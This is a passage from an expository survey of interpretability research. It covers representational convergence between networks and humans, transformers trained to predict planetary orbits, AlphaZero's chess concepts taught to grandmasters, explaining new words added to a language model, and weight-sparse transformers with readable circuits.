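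In a small collection, the only other car may be the closest match for a photograph of a car, so both models find it. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Shi and colleagues agree that part of the fall in overlap comes from the test itself, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer to the original item.

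Koepke and colleagues also found that the benefit of better language models levelled off among recent ones. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report that the benefit continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. But even then, the representations of a vision model and a language model are much less similar than those of two models that process the same kind of input.

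### Comparing networks with people

Networks could develop representations that are similar to one another's but not to people's. A common test of similarity to people is the odd-one-out task, in which participants see three items and pick the one least like the other two. A network's choice is the item outside the pair with the most similar representations. Random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time.

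*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a reverse dictionary task. Each model saw a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the researchers recorded the activations from which it predicted "moon". Across 67 models, those that named things well arranged the concepts in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more.

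The arrangement in LLaMA3-70B, the most closely studied model, also resembled the human one. Its similarities correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. On the odd-one-out task, it matched people's choices 52.4% of the time. The best achievable score was about 67.7%, because people are not fully consistent.

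The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, but Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them. Both findings can be true, because text may show that orange is close to red but not that people would group two particular objects by colour.

Vision models have a different weakness, in comparing broadly different kinds of things. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to choose the odd one out among such things. Ordinary vision models matched the majority's choice 36.1% to 57.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 61.9% of the time. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Several models did much better at telling one category from another, which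 is close to what classifiers learn to do.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a model to real human choices, used it to generate many more judgements, and trained the vision models on these. The vision models' scores on the broad categories rose to between 65.7% and 68.6%, which is higher than the agreement among people because the majority's choice is more predictable than an individual's. In 32 of 40 tests, the retrained models were also better at learning to classify images from one example per class. Human categories therefore helped these models generalize, although the models had not learned them from ordinary training. As the models became more like people, they also became more like one another, so at least some of the remaining differences between networks come from training without human categories.

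*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger image classifiers were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgements. A perfect match may be impossible for a network that represents images as fixed points, because the distance between two such points is the same in every context and in both directions. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that people's judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A.

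### Whether people can interpret larger vision models

None of these comparisons tests whether people can understand what a network's parts do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with nine vision models and more than 130,000 responses. For each of 767 units, such as neurons, participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly. They had to pick which of two new images activated it strongly.

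When the examples were natural images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network Olah had found easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, so the improvement Olah saw did not continue in later models. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose new images that activated the units slightly less extremely, accuracy fell sharply. Participants had learned to recognise the clearest cases without understanding the units' general behaviour.

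A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found a flaw in this test. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the wrong image. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models.

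Colin and colleagues therefore designed two new tests. They first used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into components, each meant to correspond to one concept. Participants studied examples of a component, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six models.

On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored 86 for a standard image classifier. Four foundation models (models trained on broad data for many uses) of about the same size scored between 71 and 79.7. The classifier also did better on the descriptions. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model.

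Models that performed better on vision tasks were not significantly easier to interpret. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, and for classification and segmentation (dividing an image into objects and regions), the trend was for better models to be harder to interpret. Components were easier to interpret in models where they were active in small regions of an image. They were also easier to interpret in models that agreed with people about broad similarities, but agreement about fine visual similarities made no clear difference.

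*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers a partial counterexample to Olah's conjecture. It estimates interpretability with automatic measures, which it compares with human judgements. Smaller, less capable convolutional networks, an older type of vision model, often scored lower, as the conjecture would predict. But vision transformers, a newer type, often did too. A training penalty that favoured sparse activity improved interpretability, so a simplicity pressure can help when researchers choose it for that purpose.

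### Why similar geometry may not help a reader

Colin and colleagues' results suggest that networks with more human-like categories have parts that people recognise more easily. Shared geometry could also save work, because an explanation of one network's concepts might apply to another that arranges them the same way. But these measures do not show how a network reaches its answers.

The measures described above ignore the role of individual neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons represents a cat as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 1). It is easy to see that the first neuron responds to the cat and the second to the car. Rotating both points by 45° gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is unchanged, so every measure would count the two arrangements as identical. But the second neuron now responds equally to both, and neither neuron stands for the cat or the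 car alone.

The measures also compare the results of a computation without showing its steps. For example, the Clock and Pizza procedures both place numbers on circles but combine the numbers differently.

Similar geometry also does not establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy, the difficulty of saying whether an internal state stands for one thing or for any of several things that produce it. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, two networks may group the same photographs together, one because of the cows and the other because of the grass. To tell the networks apart, a researcher would have to show them a cow on a beach or change their activations, and see how they respond.

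A network may also contain a human-like arrangement of representations without using it. Xu and colleagues obtained such an arrangement by prompting models with descriptions and matching words, and they caution that language models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

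## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion allows a more direct test than comparing representations, because people already know the law behind it. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law is short, and it covers moons and falling objects as well as planets. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners tend to arrive at the concepts people use. If that is right, a network that predicts orbits well should contain something like this law.

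But people could predict orbits before they had this law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits without mentioning forces. In his account, each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus (one of two special points inside the ellipse), and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton later derived these rules from his laws of gravitation and motion.

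### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions every week or every six months and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The transformer's predictions explained over 99.99% of the variance in position on solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet stays where it is.

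The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest. They had rescaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. The correct forces point at the sun and shrink with the square of the distance, but the network predicted them poorly.

The researchers next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then took five random samples of its predictions, calling each sample a galaxy, and ran symbolic regression on each one. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

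| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Symbolic regression itself can work. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the method recovered Newton's law from the predictor's outputs in all five samples.

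Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. They may be reading too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and three of the formulas don't contain the distance r. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well. The table is therefore good evidence that the network's force predictions follow no simple law, but weak evidence that the network contains a different law for each sample.

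The task was also difficult because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which hardly affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from its positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their motion. Symbolic regression gave m₁/exp(r) for that network, which is also wrong.

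### The inductive-bias probe

Forces are only one quantity that a network could compute from Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when its data leave the matter open. Their inductive-bias probe checks whether a network's preferences match a proposed account of the world. For orbits, it works as follows:

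1. Choose the state, the set of quantities that determines what happens next. In Newtonian mechanics these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
2. Invent 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In every task, the answer is a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
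5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the answers are across the tasks.
6. Do the same for an "oracle" that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The measure in the fifth step is

I(x, x′) = −average of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]² over all tasks D

where m_D(x) is the answer to input x from the copy trained on task D. A value near zero means that the two inputs get nearly the same answer in every task.

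Two moments with almost the same state must have almost the same correct answer, whichever weighted sum the task uses. A network that extrapolates from the Newtonian state should therefore give them similar answers on every task. The orbit network often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

The same probe suggests that networks may instead learn to distinguish states mainly by what can come next. A transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the probe found only a weak tendency to use the state of the board. The network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When a network was fine-tuned to reproduce the board, its incorrect boards often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

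### Two ways to predict the next position

The network did not need to learn about forces to predict the orbit data either, because Kepler's laws were enough to predict every position. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time.

A small example shows how the two methods differ. Let the star be at (0, 0), and choose units in which G times its mass is 1. A planet's last two positions, recorded 0.2 time units apart, are (−0.388, 0.782) and (−0.600, 0.800).

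Newton's method needs only these two positions. Without any force, the planet would repeat its last move and reach (−0.812, 0.818). But the star pulls it inward. The planet's distance from the star is 1, so its acceleration is 1/1² = 1 in the direction of the star, or (0.6, −0.8). The rule for the next position is

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + 0.2² × acceleration

The last term is (0.024, −0.032), which moves the prediction to (−0.788, 0.786).

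Kepler's method uses the whole track. The planet's earlier positions all lie on the ellipse

(x + 0.6)² + (y/0.8)² = 1

and the line from the star has swept out an area of 0.08 in every step. The next position is the point on the ellipse at which the line has swept out another 0.08. This is also (−0.788, 0.786).

If the recorded current position is off by 0.01, Newton's method roughly doubles the error in a single step, whereas Kepler's method can average out such errors over a long track.

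More observations of the same motion may never show which law produced it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object on a circular orbit of radius 1. A force that weakens with the square of the distance and a force that grows in proportion to the distance can produce exactly the same motion. Telling them apart requires a new experiment, such as releasing the object from rest at radius 2, where its initial acceleration would be ¼ under the first law and 2 under the second. The simulated solar systems included elongated orbits, which rule out the second law, but Kepler's and Newton's accounts agree on all of them.

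### How context length changes what a network computes

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer's context length, the number of earlier positions it can use, affects which of the two accounts it resembles. They first changed how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The symbols don't show which bins are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the data, as with the one-hot numbers in modular addition.

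The original network had learned the planet's coordinates only roughly. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some quantity) on its embeddings explained about 86% of the variance in each coordinate, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

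They then used linear probes to look for the size and components of the force, and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. The table shows roughly how much of the variance the probes explained.

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew, the networks became steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian. They also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the Keplerian method's resistance to noise. The pressure to predict accurately therefore favoured Kepler's method, and the researchers obtained Newton's by limiting the context to two positions. This limit made Kepler's method harder but still possible, because two positions are enough to work out the ellipse when the star's mass is known.

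The labels "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" are less secure than the scores make them seem, because each kind of network also encoded the other's quantities fairly well. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of their network's computation, but Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not establish which quantities their networks use to make predictions. The star's mass was also the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position.

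In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about this work, Liu points out that people can predict a ball's flight without Newton's equations. Several accounts may work equally well when there is only one task. Liu expects more varied tasks to favour using forces, because fitting simple curves fails for chaotic motion. Such variety would create a generalization pressure towards Newton's law, but the context-length experiments did not test this.

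### Whether the probe damaged what it measured

A network might encode forces and still fail the tests, because fine-tuning changes its weights. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network fixed and fitted only a linear probe. They tested it on orbits unlike those in training:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
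|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the fixed network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning had also weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. The network could fit those data without encoding some of the quantities it had used before.

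Their results show that a failed fine-tuning test is poor evidence that a network contains nothing about forces, but they don't show that the network uses Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for at most about 83% of the variance in the force, and Liu and colleagues reached about 90% in networks they classed as Keplerian. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their probe's output, they found a 1/r² term added to a leftover expression in the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r², so the recovered formula is only partly right.

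The inductive-bias probe is still useful in practice because it measures how well a network can apply what it has learned. Among the networks Vafa and colleagues tested on Othello, those with better probe scores also did better on new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

### From predicting orbits to new tasks

The orbit network generalized very well to predicting planets in new solar systems from the same simulator as its training data, but this skill did not carry over to predicting forces. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) examined this gap with similar transformers in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and scored the direction of its other force predictions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting a direction at right angles to the true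 force.

A network trained only to predict the next position scored 0.34 on average. Another predicted positions relative to the star and also learned how its representation of each planet should change from one moment to the next. It scored 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These results come from one training run of each network. The fine-tuning also changed all the weights, so it could have caused the same damage that Internò and colleagues describe. The network that was best at forces was not the best at predicting ordinary orbits, which is further evidence that skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

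Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, whose training text contained plenty of physics. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. A model trained on many statements of Newton's law can therefore still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

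### Readable laws that are hard to find

Kepler's and Newton's accounts both pass the first two tests of readability, since people devised them and teach them to students. If Liu and colleagues have interpreted their networks correctly, training conditions can determine which of two readable laws a network learns, and better prediction can favour the less general one. But they found Keplerian quantities in networks that received ordinary coordinates, and nobody has shown that the original network, with its 7,000 bins, follows either account. It may combine partial rules that have no short description, even though it predicts orbits almost perfectly.

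Even a familiar law is difficult to extract. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must know in advance what to look for when they use a probe. They knew to try ellipses and forces, just as a reader of a scrambled addition table has to suspect addition.

An earlier project avoided this difficulty by choosing in advance which part of the network would learn the law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on 30 years of motion of the sun, planets and large moons. According to Vafa and colleagues, the network had Newton's laws of motion built in and had to learn the law of gravitation. Symbolic regression then had to describe only the component that computed the force, and it recovered Newton's formula.

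## AlphaZero's chess concepts and whether people can learn them

The researchers who studied the orbit network already knew which laws to look for. Chess is a harder case, because the strongest programs play far better than any person and may rely on ideas that nobody has named. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned only by playing against itself, so it must have developed any human chess concepts it contains independently. It may also contain concepts that people don't have, which they may or may not be able to learn.

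AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and estimates who will win. The search uses the network to explore promising sequences of moves before AlphaZero chooses its next move. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. Training does not reward the network for representing positions the way people do.

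### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes, the same kind of fitted weighted sum that Liu and colleagues used on orbit networks, to look for human concepts. McGrath's team treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for ideas such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. They wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

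They fitted a separate probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in training. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. A penalty kept most of each probe's weights at zero, so the probe had little capacity to compute the concept itself.

For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw position. They also did badly on the network until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy then rose quickly, mostly over the first ten layers. In a longer preprint of the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that from step 64,000, probes explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

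The researchers also tried to use the pieces each side had left to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The implied piece values settled close to the ones beginners learn. Among broader concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described a similar order from the games alone, before seeing these results. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and that later versions improved most in attacking and defending the king.

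These findings support the claim that learners in the same world as people come to share human concepts, although here the world is a game that people designed. The rules make a queen more useful than a pawn for any player, so tracking the difference helps a program play well.

### Where the fit was poor

Probes never predicted some concepts well. Many of these involved pawns, for example the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The probes themselves may be the cause, since the penalty discourages them from using many activations and there are usually more pawns than other pieces.

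Other concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. After step 100,000, Stockfish's measure of material was less predictable from the later layers, and its measure of threats also became harder to predict. The network may have used this information early and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Its own measures of material and threats may also have diverged from Stockfish's.

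One group of errors came from a difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall score favoured White far more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for the rest of an exchange, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the moves still to come.

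The largest gap is in the second half of the network. Accuracy for most concepts stopped rising by about the tenth layer, which suggests that the later layers compute something that isn't on the researchers' list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into components without using human concepts, and they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

Separate training runs also led to different playing preferences, even though the networks shared concepts. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply a similar probability.

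### What a successful probe establishes

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation on the network's activations can recover a concept in positions the probe was not trained on. The position already contains this information, so the network only makes it easier to extract.

The probe may still have found something that only correlates with the concept. Researchers usually test for this by changing the concept alone and seeing what happens, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is the only piece shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so the move changes at least two concepts.

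A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later found evidence that AlphaZero uses some human concepts. When they shifted its activations in the direction that represented a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was largest for the directions that had predicted their concepts best.

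### Extracting concepts that have no name

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the moves AlphaZero chooses. In each position, AlphaZero's search finds one best sequence of moves and several weaker ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains why AlphaZero ranks the best sequence above the others, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, called a concept vector.

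Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the best sequence, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a weaker one. The concept vector v is the smallest vector that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, for every t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The size of v is the sum of its entries' absolute values, and keeping it small is a simplicity pressure that favours vectors with few nonzero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the best sequence has to score higher than the others by some minimum amount.

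Suppose a layer had only three activations. In the best sequence, they are (3, 1, 2) after the first move and (4, 0, 1) after the second. In the weaker sequence, they are (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 0). If the best sequence must score at least 1 higher after each move, the smallest vector that works is (½, 0, 0). It gives the best sequence scores of 1.5 and 2, and the weaker one 0.5 and 1. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 activations, and they compared the best sequence with several weaker ones that branched off at different moves. For plans that prevent something from happening, they reversed the inequality.

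They applied this method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Such positions are more likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many vectors found this way could describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn from them. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's best sequence of moves from a weaker one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions.

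The researchers trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples they report, students improved much more when trained on prototypes than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

They then checked whether the remaining concepts were absent from human games. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and as many from its own games, and extracted the main patterns in each set of activations. For each concept vector, they calculated

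novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

where the error is the squared distance between the vector and the best copy that can be built from those patterns. They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both stages.

The novelty score is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people, because it compares games, and people may know ideas that seldom appear in their games. Schut and colleagues also point out that almost any new chess idea resembles some general principle players already know, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

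### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers tested 13 of these concepts on four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

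| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

On one of the concepts, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, then retreated to e3 when Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where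 it was.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king to open lines of attack, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, and they describe the concept only loosely, as exploiting weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. The grandmaster seems to have learned the concept even though the researchers could not define it.

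The researchers acknowledge that the study is a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. The researchers consider this less likely because grandmasters routinely look for such moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random.

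The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, the standard error for an average of 0.85 must be at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than reported.

Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of learning. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned the move in their notes and then chose another. In one position from the 2023 preprint, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also led to a draw but gave a human opponent more chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so its training did not favour setting traps for a weaker one.

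### Asking a language model to explain a concept

The puzzles avoided the need to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead added a new word to the vocabulary of a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for, and a response of that kind, such as a one-sentence answer.

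The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant, which no training example had explained. To check the explanation, they replaced the word with it in the original request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from the model's usual ones, and 100% means they showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

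| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A larger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to a list of questions about each word. Most of these descriptions worked nearly as well as the word itself. The description for the use of "like" did not, and even its partial success may be misleading. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the larger model based it on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, rather than on any explanation Gemma gave of the concept.

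An explanation can also pass this check without making sense to people. In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word. Hewitt and colleagues thought this was a mistake until they asked for a "lack answer" and the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. They call such words machine-only synonyms.

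The score of 127% for wrong answers shows another weakness of plug-in evaluation. That description included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a person who read the description would get a poor idea of the training examples. Plug-in evaluation tests whether an explanation produces the measured behaviour, so a description of somewhat different behaviour can also score well.

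The researchers chose the seven concepts themselves, and all were simple, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can explain a concept people lack. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, their blog post about this work, argues that existing human words won't be enough to describe the concepts of more capable models. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know when to trust a model's explanations of new words.

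### Unfamiliar and unlearnable concepts

A concept is unfamiliar if people don't have it, and unlearnable if they couldn't acquire it even with good teaching. Arguments about alien concepts in AI systems often treat these as the same thing. In the chess study, grandmasters at first missed AlphaZero's ideas and then applied some of them to new positions, which suggests that a concept can be unfamiliar and still learnable. This gives some support to Olah's hope that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's concepts with effort.

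The grandmasters did not learn to read the network, however. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position has learned when an idea applies, but not how the network computes it. Chess pupils likewise learn from stronger players without being able to inspect their brains.

Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that failed their test of teachability, so the result was partly built into the selection. But the student in that test was an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design and kind of training, so passing it did not guarantee that a person could learn the concept. The discarded concepts were also not necessarily all unlearnable, since some may have been useless, or so basic that early versions already had them.

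But the objection does rule out any estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The method also missed concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and some ideas may be of little use even to them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's queen move was sound only because precise calculation ruled out a counterattack, and the grandmaster would have worried about keeping the queens on the board. To find out how common learnable concepts are, researchers would have to teach people a random sample of AlphaZero's concepts, including ones that the student network failed to learn.

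## Transformers trained to have few connections

In most of the cases so far, networks were trained for other purposes, and any readability was a by-product. Researchers can also choose a simplicity pressure to make a network easier to read. To do this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

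An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning almost all its weights are nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many unrelated functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) hypothesises that a network with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each, will be easier to understand. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections, so a tight limit on connections should favour keeping each concept in one place.

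### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each table of weights and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

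The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The search gives every node a switch. A node is a neuron or a channel, and a channel is one of the numbers that the layers pass to one another or that an attention head uses. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, lowering both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target was usually a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

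The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the model switched off, and switching off only the circuit made the model do much worse.

### How one circuit closes a string

The clearest circuit ends a string, a piece of text inside Python code, with the correct quotation mark. Python accepts both 'hello' and "hello", but the two marks have to match. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in four steps:

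1. The opening mark arrives together with a bracket as a single token, either (' or (". The embedding table writes this token into a few channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head finds the position where the detector is active. It copies the type from there to the end of the text, skipping the words in between.
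4. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

This program is easy to follow, and a person might well have written it. Extracting it took about a day of a researcher's time, as did each of two other circuits, which the researchers had picked because they looked simple. The program only partly describes the network, since the two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network and this circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning throughout the training text.

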